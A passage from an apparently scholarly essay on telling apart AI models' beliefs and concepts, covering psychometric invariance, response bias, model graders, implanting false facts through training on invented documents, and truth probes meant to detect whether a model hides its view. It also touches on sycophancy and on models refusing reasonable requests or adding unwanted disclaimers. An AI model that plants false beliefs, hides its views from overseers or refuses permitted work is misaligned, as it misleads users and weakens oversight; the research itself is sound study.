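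For the five traits in the questionnaire, the correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. If ρ is the correlation, the share of the variation that comes from bias is

(1 + ρ) / 2.

For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, which gives shares of 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Five models gave the same number to all 300 items, but the correlations among models stayed above 0.5 without them.

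These figures are shares of the variation between respondents, so the models' figure could be high partly because training left them all with similar traits. But many of the biases were also large in absolute terms. Even for leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items gave noticeably different profiles. The ten proprietary models did better than the rest, with a typical bias about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion.

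Tests based on choices have the same weakness. If the risky option in a series of lotteries is always labelled B, a model that favours the letter B will appear to prefer risk. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 questionnaires and tasks and found that models' answers to different items agreed well when nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, and hardly at all when half were reversed. The correlation between the share of reversed items and this agreement was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

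The source of the bias is unclear. A habit of agreeing with users would push every model towards the high end of the scale, but some leaned towards the low end. Response bias is neither a belief nor a concept, so a tester has to rule it out before attributing a gap in scores to either.

*MindShift* (2025) is more favourable to human questionnaires. It tested models on the MMPI, a long clinical personality inventory, after adding a bias to the prompt that should raise or lower a particular score. In large models trained to follow instructions, the scores moved in the expected direction 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The inventory's built-in checks for inconsistent answers also identified the models with untrustworthy results. This is good evidence that the loadings have the right sign, at least when a prompt sets the trait. It is little evidence about the intercepts, because scores that are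 consistently too high or too low can still move in the expected direction.

### Do the items still belong together?

People who say they usually make the first move socially also tend to say they make friends as soon as they arrive somewhere. Psychologists use factor analysis to find groups of questionnaire items whose answers are correlated in this way, and they treat each group as a measure of one trait.

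*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) tested whether answers to a 60-item questionnaire showed the expected six groups of items. The researchers compared 365 people with three OpenAI models, each of which answered about 400 times. The expected structure fitted people's answers only moderately well. One model always gave the same answer to some items, which made the analysis impossible for that model, and the researchers could not get a usable fit for the other two. They therefore couldn't run a formal test of invariance, which requires the structure to fit each set of respondents first.

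Sühr and colleagues give the example of the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loadings gives the share of variation in answers that the trait accounts for, which is 36 per cent for people but only about 6 per cent for GPT-4.

Both studies treat repeated answers from one model as if they came from many people, which makes the result hard to interpret. If GPT-4 has one fixed level of open-mindedness, its answers vary only because it picks each word with some randomness. No item could then have a high loading, however well it measured the trait.

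In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) avoided this problem by giving models information about many real people and asking the models to answer as each person would. The results were better, and one model, Gemma-4-31B, reproduced the expected five groups of personality items however much information it had about each person. But metric invariance failed in every comparison between models and people, and more than half the items had significantly different loadings.

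Consistent answers do not guarantee comparable scores. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared real and simulated people on a scale of computer skills. The two groups' answers were almost equally reliable, at 0.965 and 0.944 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but the simulated people scored 2.4 points higher on average and their scores varied about 40 per cent less. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that none of 18 models was reliable enough to stand in for students in trials of new exam questions.

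### Comparing one AI system with another

A test can also fail to be invariant between models, so leaving people out of the comparison does not necessarily avoid the problem. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of the questions in each subject right, and further training then raises its law score to 80 per cent and lowers its chemistry score to 20. Its average over all these questions rises from 60 to 71 per cent, but few people would conclude that it had become more intelligent.

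Personality scores may also differ partly because some models claim feelings and bodily sensations more readily than others. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects as different as empathy, values and well-being, yet a single dimension accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation in the models' scores. The researchers call it the Pinocchio dimension because it partly reflects how readily a model claims such experiences. Models at the high end were also less inclined to give socially desirable answers. Item properties related to these tendencies, together with four others, explained only 22.1 per cent of the variation in how strongly each item was tied to the dimension.

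If one of these models agrees with "I often feel anxious" and another does not, they might have different beliefs about themselves or different concepts of anxiety. Or training might have discouraged the second model from claiming any feelings. Plisiecki and colleagues also told the models to answer as a typical human, which helps narrow down the explanation. Models then disagreed less on some items, and a score based on those items had a correlation of 0.86 with the Pinocchio dimension.

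If the models disagreed about what counts as anxiety in a person, they should have still disagreed when describing a person. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about the models themselves. This doesn't rule out every difference in concept, because two models could agree about people even if one uses "anxious" only for living things and the other also uses it for machines.

Human questionnaires may cover the wrong traits for AI systems. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about model behaviours such as refusing reasonable requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times. Their answers formed five reliable groups, named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 of the models' responses to ordinary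 requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five qualities.

The models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to people's ratings of them, with an average correlation of 0.09. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even this could have been chance. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

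Contreras concludes that what models say about themselves is largely disconnected from what they do. That is probably right, but a model could also mean something different by "cautious". To check, a tester could remove the names from a set of responses, including the model's own, and ask the model to rate them all for caution. If its ratings match people's, it shares their concept and describes itself wrongly; otherwise, its concept may be different.

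Models do differ in how they judge particular words. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) analysed models' ratings of words for qualities such as morality and pleasantness. They set aside the ratings that models shared and each model's general tendency to rate high or low. Depending on the quality, between 4.8 and 34.0 per cent of the variation came from particular models' judgements of particular words. These differences are better candidates for differences in belief or concept than overall personality scores are, though a rating of a single word could reflect either.

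### One model in two languages

A model can also answer the same test differently in different languages. Suppose a woman has learned about skiing from textbooks and videos but has never skied. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 19 per cent of English speakers said that the person in a case like this knew how to ski, compared with 68 per cent of Japanese speakers. In another case, someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any training. Of the English speakers, 79 per cent said that this person knew how to sing well, compared with 17 per cent of Japanese speakers.

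The story supplies the facts, as in the second drug question, so a difference in concept is the most natural explanation. The Japanese phrase is also the standard translation of "know how to". A linguistic analysis that Mizumoto and colleagues cite suggests that the Japanese phrase is about how one should do something rather than whether one can.

They tested chatbots on both cases in 2024. Microsoft's Copilot followed the speakers of each language, answering no in English and yes in Japanese about skiing, and the reverse about singing. ChatGPT said no to both in both languages, although it used the same underlying model. A test that rewarded identical answers in every language would have favoured ChatGPT, even though Copilot used each phrase as speakers of that language do. But the evidence that Copilot had learned two concepts is thin. It answered each question only five times, and when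 the story was about swimming instead of skiing, it said no in Japanese as well.

In many cross-language comparisons, the cause is much less clear. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave six models questionnaires in eight languages, with 112 subscales in all. On 43 of these, scores in other languages differed from the English ones by 5 to 20.2 per cent. The largest gap was in Arabic, on a subscale about God's love as a source of self-worth. The Arabic words may have a slightly different meaning, or the models may have learned different views from Arabic texts.

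Invariance can fail even when there is little room for different concepts. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, studied how about 100 small models did on translated school maths problems and exam questions. One of their formulas was

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a, its discrimination, is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Discrimination plays much the same role as a loading. The maths problems kept roughly the same order of difficulty across 11 languages, with agreement of 0.53 on a scale where 1 means an identical order. For discrimination, agreement was only 0.19.

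Some languages are harder for models overall, so Dhar and colleagues also looked for items whose difficulty changed by more than the language's overall difficulty would explain. They found some. A clumsy translation can cause such a change in an arithmetic problem, so the change alone is not good evidence that the model has a different concept of addition in Telugu.

A stable ranking may be enough for some purposes. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested the cultural values of eleven models in English and Russian, using 224 short scenarios, each followed by two reasonable options. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable, even though absolute scores could move by more than 20 per cent of the scale when the conditions changed.

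A response bias could also keep the models' ranking stable. The researchers always presented the options in the same order, and the second option counted towards the score in 129 of the 141 cases where they could identify which one did. A model that tends to choose the second option would score high in both languages, whatever its values. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to repeat the test with the options switched.

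### How many independent models are there?

Researchers estimate loadings and intercepts from a sample of respondents. People in a survey are mostly unrelated, but AI models often share an origin. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few originals.

A formula from survey research shows how much this can matter. If n respondents come in families of size m, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same family, they carry about as much information as

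n / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent respondents. Suppose 56 models belong to eight families of seven, with a correlation of 0.5 within each. They are then worth only 56 / 4 = 14 independent models.

Contreras checked for this by repeating his analysis with one developer's models left out each time. Nearly all the items stayed in the same groups. But the verbosity group changed considerably without OpenAI's four models, so this apparent dimension of AI systems may depend heavily on one company's models. Models from the same family can still score very differently. On the Pinocchio dimension, where scores ran from about −10 to 8, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3.

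Leaving out one developer does not remove the influence of data that all developers share. If ten models from ten companies learned about a drug from the same case reports, they may all put its rate of serious reactions at 4 per 1,000. Their agreement would be little better evidence than one model's answer. If all ten also judged the drug unsafe, that would not show that AI systems in general have a strict concept of "safe", because the judgements might only reflect the same misleading reports.

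### When a model does the grading

Many evaluations now use one model to grade another's answers, so the scores depend partly on the grader's concepts. Suppose three drugs cause 0.2, 1 and 3 serious reactions per 1,000 patients, and every model knows this. A person calls a drug "safe" if the rate is below 2, but the grader uses a cut-off of 0.5. A model that shares the person's cut-off calls the first two drugs safe and scores two out of three, while a model that shares the grader's cut-off gets full marks. The score measures how closely each model's use of "safe" matches the grader's, and anyone who took it as a measure of medical knowledge would prefer the model that doesn't share the person's cut-off.

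Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a method that can measure some of these differences. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated social media comments that people had already rated on ten items, such as whether a comment was insulting, dehumanised someone or counted as hate speech. For two neighbouring answers to an item, the formula is

log odds of the more hateful answer = hatefulness − difficulty − severity − threshold.

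Hatefulness is a property of the comment, difficulty of the item and severity of the rater. The threshold depends on which two answers are being compared. A rater with high severity needs a more hateful comment before choosing the more hateful answer, so severity is a kind of cut-off. If a comment's hatefulness is 1 and the difficulty and threshold are 0, a rater with a severity of 0 chooses the more hateful answer 73 per cent of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 chooses it half the time.

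A tester can correct for severity if it is the same on every item, much as a school can adjust for a strict examiner. But the models also differed from people on particular items. They had a higher threshold than people for saying that a comment dehumanised someone or called for violence or genocide, and a lower one for calling it hate speech. The models and the people read the same comments, so a difference in concept is a plausible explanation. Beliefs could still play a part, for example if they disagreed about whether a writer was joking.

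Standard checks could easily have missed this. A scale built from the models' ratings put the comments in almost the same order as the human scale, with a correlation of 0.92. The models also agreed well with each other on the violence item, even though they did not use its five possible answers in a sensible order.

Contreras found signs of a similar problem. He had three models grade the same responses as his human raters, with no grader rating a model from its own developer. The rated models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the graders' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. Models may share an idea of responsiveness that differs from people's, although with 25 models the gap between the correlations could be due to chance. The graders' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's. People may consider an answer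 wordy only when it contains things they didn't need.

### Is strict invariance too much to ask?

Strict invariance often fails between groups of people as well. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that we can hardly expect models to match people more closely than people from different cultures match each other. It calls the use of such tests to judge models "both trivial and irrelevant". The human data give this objection some support. The expected personality structure fitted Peereboom and colleagues' British sample only moderately well, and in one of Zhang and Ma's two datasets the human answers did not form five clean groups either.

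Researchers who compare cultures have had the same argument. Didenko and colleagues describe how the political scientist Christian Welzel and others said the problem of non-invariance was overstated, and Meuleman and colleagues replied that ignoring it distorts the conclusions. Welzel's index of values, which part of GYROval is based on, fails the strict test between countries.

Strict invariance is indeed a high standard, and narrowly missing it need not ruin a comparison. But if a questionnaire works differently in two countries, that is a reason to distrust the comparison between them too, not a reason to trust comparisons between people and models. Models also fail much easier tests. For example, comparing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items requires only that respondents who agree more with a statement tend to agree less with its opposite. On all five traits, people passed this test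 and the models failed it.

A middle course is to find the items that work the same way in both groups and base the comparison on those. But a tester needs some trusted items to check the others against, and won't detect a shift that affects every item in the same way.

When invariance fails, the cause could be a difference in concept, a response bias, a bad translation or a trait that models do not have, and the failure does not show which. Sühr and colleagues say that the cause does not matter, since any cause prevents us from using the item to compare a model with people, but this is true only if all we want is a score. Passing the test does not prove that the concepts match either, since errors in a model's estimates can cancel out an unusual cut-off.

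The items that fail are still useful, because they show a tester where people and models may differ in belief or concept. For the comments that people call dehumanising and models do not, the tester could first switch the order of the answers, in case the models merely favour one position. They could then separate belief from concept as with the drug, by explaining what each writer meant in one conversation and defining "dehumanise" in another.

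## What do training interventions and internal evidence add?

A tester who asked those questions about dehumanising comments would reach a diagnosis but could not check it, because nobody knows beforehand how the models differ from people. Training lets a researcher create a difference on purpose and then check whether a behavioural test identifies it.

Suppose a model, like the person in the drug example, estimates that the drug causes 1 serious reaction per 1,000 patients and calls a drug safe if the rate is below 2. The researcher trains one copy of the model on articles that report 4 reactions per 1,000, and another on articles in which doctors call a drug safe only if the rate is below 0.5. Both copies now say that the drug is not safe. A tester who doesn't know how each copy was trained asks both the three drug questions and has to say which one has the false belief. If the researcher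 prepared 20 copies, tossing a coin to choose the training for each, a tester who guessed would get 15 or more right about 2 per cent of the time.

Researchers have tried both kinds of change, but in separate studies.

### Training a model on a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights. Some were plausible, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, after the model's training data ended. Others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

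They compared three methods. One put a persuasive description of the false fact in the prompt, and another altered selected weights. The third trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model brought up the fact in unrelated conversations.

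One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. To see how far the belief had spread, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that were given the false facts in a prompt or trained on documents containing them usually answered in line with them, except when the facts were absurd. Altering the weights directly worked poorly.

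To test the models under pressure, the researchers told each one that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and they had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while document-trained models mostly kept it, again except when it was absurd, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. More reasoning also made little difference, at least in a test of six facts with another model, Qwen3-32B.

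So a researcher can give a model a false belief that behaves much like its other beliefs. A plausible detail such as a drug's reaction rate should work well, but gravity would be a bad choice. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it, so it is hard to say what the model believed. Dalton's problem also applies, because if the inverse square law is part of the concept of gravity, training against it changes the concept as well as a belief.

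### Training a model on a new definition

In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) tried to change how language models define concepts. They collected 452 concepts with 8,767 examples and replaced each concept's definition with another concept's. A model might have to learn, for instance, that a publisher is a very tall building. If it really adopted that definition, it should stop counting Victoria University Press as a publisher.

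The table gives results for two of the four models. "Definition learned" is the percentage of the new definition that the model predicted correctly, word by word. "Examples dropped" is the percentage of old examples that the model no longer classified under the concept. ROME and MEMIT are methods for altering selected weights.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: definition learned | Llama 2 7B: examples dropped | Mistral 7B: definition learned | Mistral 7B: examples dropped |
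|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | 100 | 0.7 | 100 | 0 |
| ROME | 92.5 | 32.7 | 96.5 | 10.6 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 30.8 | 95.2 | 16.8 |
| Definition in the prompt | 89.2 | 3.8 | 90.2 | 0.4 |

These results used a new definition taken from a related concept, so some old examples may still have fitted it. But the figures were similar when the definition came from an unrelated concept.

After further training, Llama 2 predicted every word of the new definitions correctly. It did less well at writing definitions itself: 366 were closer to the new definition and 71 kept to the original. Yet it sorted examples almost exactly as before. If a concept is what a system uses to sort cases, its concepts had hardly changed. This resembles the potemkins that Mancoridis and colleagues described, where a model defines a word one way and uses it another, except that here the researchers caused the mismatch.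 ROME and MEMIT changed how the model sorted more of the examples, but the measure counts only examples that the model no longer places under the word. It doesn't test whether the model now classes skyscrapers as publishers, so a model that could no longer apply the word properly would also score well.

The models in the bottom row were shown the new definition when sorting but mostly ignored it. The same could happen with the drug question that supplies a definition of "safe". A model that ignored the definition would keep answering "not safe", and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had a different estimate of the risk. The models in the table are small and date from 2023 or earlier. Current models probably follow definitions better, but a tester should check that they do.

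Slocum and colleagues changed only facts and Wang and colleagues changed only definitions, so neither study compared a copy that had a false belief with a copy that had an altered concept. The experiment with the two drug copies remains to be done. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the copy with the altered concept would be harder to make, because after training on articles about a stricter standard, it might be able to state the standard without applying it.

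She could check by describing invented drugs with stated rates to that copy and looking for its cut-off. But the tester will later ask it the same kind of question, so a copy that passes her check will almost certainly pass the test too. To avoid this circularity, she needs evidence that doesn't come from the copy's answers.

### Starting from all the facts

Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour as evidence. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis imagined starting with all the physical facts about a man called Karl and working out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. On this version of radical interpretation, what happens in Karl's brain counts as evidence alongside what he says.

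Chalmers proposes a third version for machines, in which the interpreter starts from the computational facts. For a neural network, these include its weights, inputs and outputs, history, and activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text). Lewis admitted that his own version was not a practical task, since nobody knows all the physical facts about a person. But people with access to a model's weights know nearly all the computational facts about it, although they may not know what those facts mean.

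Chalmers adds relevant facts about the environment, and Burge's two patients show why these are needed. A complete scan of both patients would have missed the difference between their concepts of arthritis, because that difference came from how their communities used the word. The same problem might arise for identical copies of a model working in communities that use a word differently.

Internal evidence could still separate systems that behave alike. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two standards for an explanation of a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The model that overestimates every drug's risk by a factor of four and the accurate model with a cut-off of 0.5 give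 the same verdicts, so an explanation that reproduces those verdicts would be behaviourally faithful to both models but explanatorily faithful to at most one.

Chalmers also distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which tries to find out which concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which tries to find out what it believes, wants or supposes. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to tell what a system represents, because "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". His long-term goal is a thought log, which would list a system's attitudes as it runs. For a chess program, an entry might record a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win.

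Current methods are better at finding concepts. One method trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the list had 34 million entries, of which about 100 were nonzero at a time. One entry was nonzero for both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers increased its value, the model talked constantly about the bridge.

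That entry also responded to other bridges, so it may not be a concept of that bridge alone. Another entry was active when the model flattered people, but as Chalmers points out, a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy.

### Reading beliefs with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build one for truth, they collect statements that they have labelled true or false, run each through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last word. The probe never sees the text. In its simplest form it calculates

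P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the list of activations, and training adjusts the weights w and the number b until the results match the labels.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose h is (3, 1) for "Paris is in France" and (1, 3) for "Rome is in France". With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the probe gives the true statement a probability of 0.88 and the false one 0.12. The direction of w is then a candidate for the model's internal representation of truth.

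Early probes of this kind did poorly on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30B, following a method of Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. The probes were right about 82 per cent of the time on scientific facts they had not seen in training, but only about 40 per cent of the time on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

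Another method, from Collin Burns and colleagues, used no labels. It looked for a pattern in the activations that gave a sentence and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests it was right 50 to 57 per cent of the time, where 50 is the lowest possible score, and it had usually just learned to detect negation. They argue that even a better version could go wrong, because truth is not the only property that satisfies the rule. For any sentence x and any property C, such as being commonly believed,

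P(x is true and C) + P(x is false or not C) = 1.

A probe that had found "true and commonly believed" would therefore pass.

Later work has overcome much of the trouble with negation. Friedman and Duede describe a study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found a clear direction for truth in sufficiently large models and could change how a model treated a statement by altering the model's activations. Another group found two directions, one for truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is negated. That would help explain the early failures, since a probe trained only on positive sentences could easily mix the two. By 2025, Slocum and colleagues had trained probes on 200 statements and found that the probes worked on other sets of simple facts.

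Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it treats "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and it works for combinations of sentences.
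- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing an answer.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and seeing whether the model's answers change. For example, someone might ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If the model recommends the umbrella, but switches to the newspaper when researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it was probably using that representation.

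Even if all four conditions hold, we may not know whether two systems differ in belief or concept. Suppose a perfect truth probe shows that the model takes "This drug is safe" to be false. Its "no" was then sincere, which is useful to know if it might have been hiding its view. But Davidson assumed that his interpreter knew which sentences the speaker held true, and the interpreter still had to separate belief from meaning. The researcher therefore has to apply elimination inside the model, by probing a sentence such as "This drug causes fewer than 2 serious reactions per 1,000 patients".

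### Where the labels come from

Training a probe to find the model's concept of "safe" could give a misleading result. Suppose a model represents every drug's rate accurately and calls a drug safe only below 0.5. A researcher labels a set of drugs using the human cut-off of 2 and trains a probe on them. Because the model's activations encode the rate, the probe learns to separate drugs below 2 from the rest and matches her labels perfectly. She might then report that the model has the human concept of safety, although the cut-off of 2 came from her labels.

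Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting share prices with the help of an uncle who is always wrong. A forecaster who reverses everything he says will do well, but her forecasts are not his beliefs. Similarly, a probe can extract correct answers from a model that uses the information quite differently.

If the researcher labelled the drugs with the model's own verdicts, the probe would put the boundary at 0.5, which is the right cut-off for this model, but she would have got it from the model's behaviour. Changing the activations would be more informative. If she moved the stored rate from 1 to 0.4 and the model switched to calling the drug safe, she would know that the rate affects the verdict and roughly where the cut-off lies.

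Chalmers reports an experiment of this sort in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that probes could read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations to represent a black tile as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Friedman and Duede note, however, that later researchers got very different results when they labelled the squares by whose turn it was instead of by colour.

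### New words for a model's concepts

A model may also sort things into categories that no human label matches. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words for such categories. If researchers find something in a network that responds differently to positive and negative reviews, calling it "sentiment" may lead them to assume it matches the human concept, while a separate name would remind them to check.

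Hewitt and colleagues show one way to define such a word. They add it to a model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent it. To create a word for answers that Gemma, a Google model, rates as good, they had Gemma write several answers to each request and score them. They then trained the word so that, when asked for an answer with that quality, Gemma favoured those it had scored highest.

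On Gemma's own five-point scale, answers to requests for something extremely good in this sense averaged 3.8, and answers to requests for something extremely not good averaged 3.2. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused, and it often gave refusals its lowest scores. This is evidence about its standards that its use of the ordinary word "good" might not provide.

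However, the new word captures whatever influenced the scores, including Gemma's beliefs. Gemma might prefer one tiramisu recipe because it values detail, or because it wrongly believes the other would not set. To isolate the concept, the researchers would have to train the word on answers where Gemma and people agree about the relevant facts. For example, a word for a model's concept of "safe" could be trained on descriptions of invented drugs with stated rates of adverse reactions.

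### Finding a concept without understanding it

Hewitt and colleagues hope that people can learn machine concepts. This hope has some support, because researchers have extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider a more extreme possibility, that a model relies on a distinction for which people have no adequate concept.

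Their proposal separates finding a representation from saying what it means. Researchers might reliably locate a representation, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, yet find no description that fits. In a hypothetical example, one internal feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model's distinction might be more precise.

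Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. A network with N possible internal states has 2ᴺ ways to divide those states into two groups. Ten states allow 1,024 divisions, and a real network allows so many that people could never describe most of them in a usable way. This is true, but it is equally true of other systems with many states, such as a car engine. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these divisions play no part in how the model works, and that only experiments can show whether it uses any that people cannot understand.

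Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite, that people can understand any method a network learns that works on new cases. They say their kind of research can succeed only if this is true, but they don't claim it has been shown. The record so far seems to favour them, since researchers keep finding familiar concepts in networks, such as truth, refusal and sentiment. But Pierucci and colleagues reply that research methods that start from human labels will mostly find human concepts, whatever else the networks contain.

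If a tester can't find a rule that fits a model's use of "risky", she might conclude that the model has no stable concept, but it may be following a rule that she cannot express. If the model gives the same verdicts when she repeats the questions, that is some evidence of a stable concept. Much stronger evidence would be a single internal feature that predicted the model's verdicts on new cases and changed them when researchers altered it, even if nobody could say what the concept was.

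### Does internal evidence need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede argue that methods for reading a model's internals are not enough on their own. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A doctor may treat a patient as infectious until the test results arrive without believing that he is. Her acceptance guides what she does and fits with her other plans, so an internal state behind it could look much like a belief when probed. To tell the two apart, a tester has to watch the system in many situations and see whether the state changes with the stakes, as acceptance does, or with the evidence, as belief should.

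Slocum and colleagues' results support this point. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the prompted false facts as true, just as they did after document training. Yet the prompted models often dropped those facts under pressure, so in this case a behavioural test revealed a difference that the probes did not detect.

A more demanding kind of probe did better in one respect. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to separate false statements from true ones. These probes detected most of the false facts, including many implanted by training on documents, but they missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

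Slocum and colleagues warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief", so the model may not have secretly disbelieved the facts that the probes detected. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of this. To find out whether the difference matters, a researcher would have to check whether it ever affects what the model does.

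Behaviour may also be part of what gives an internal state its meaning. Chalmers describes two common views of what determines what a state represents. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as a cell in the eye might represent edges because it fires when edges are present. The other is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. He reports that many theorists now combine the two, since the first works best for perception and the second for abstract concepts such as democracy.

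To interpret a number inside a model, a researcher may need to look at how the model uses it. Suppose she finds a number in each of the two drug models that rises with a drug's true rate. For a drug with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the number is 8 in the first model and 2 in the second. She can't conclude that the first model's estimate is higher, because the models may store rates on different scales. But if the number leads the first model to plan hospital beds for 4 patients in every 1,000 and the second to plan for 1, this behaviour gives her good reason to think that their estimates differ.

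The internal evidence is still useful. Once she knows the scale, she can interpret the number when the model's answer is uninformative, for example because the model is too cautious to call any drug safe. Internal evidence may also help explain why an edit can change how a model defines a word without changing how it classifies examples. When Wang and colleagues traced how Llama 2 handled "publisher", they found that defining the word and classifying an example depended on somewhat different parts of the network.

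Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can contribute, but think behaviour should come first. They cite research on fish that navigate using electricity. Scientists had studied the fish's responses to signals that covered the whole body, and realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produce much narrower signals. When they then used narrow signals in the laboratory, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

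The experiment with the drug copies could measure how much internal evidence adds by comparing two groups of testers. One group would have only the copies' answers, while the other would also have readings of the reaction rate from inside each copy and could alter them. The benefit of the extra access would be how many more copies, if any, the second group identified correctly.
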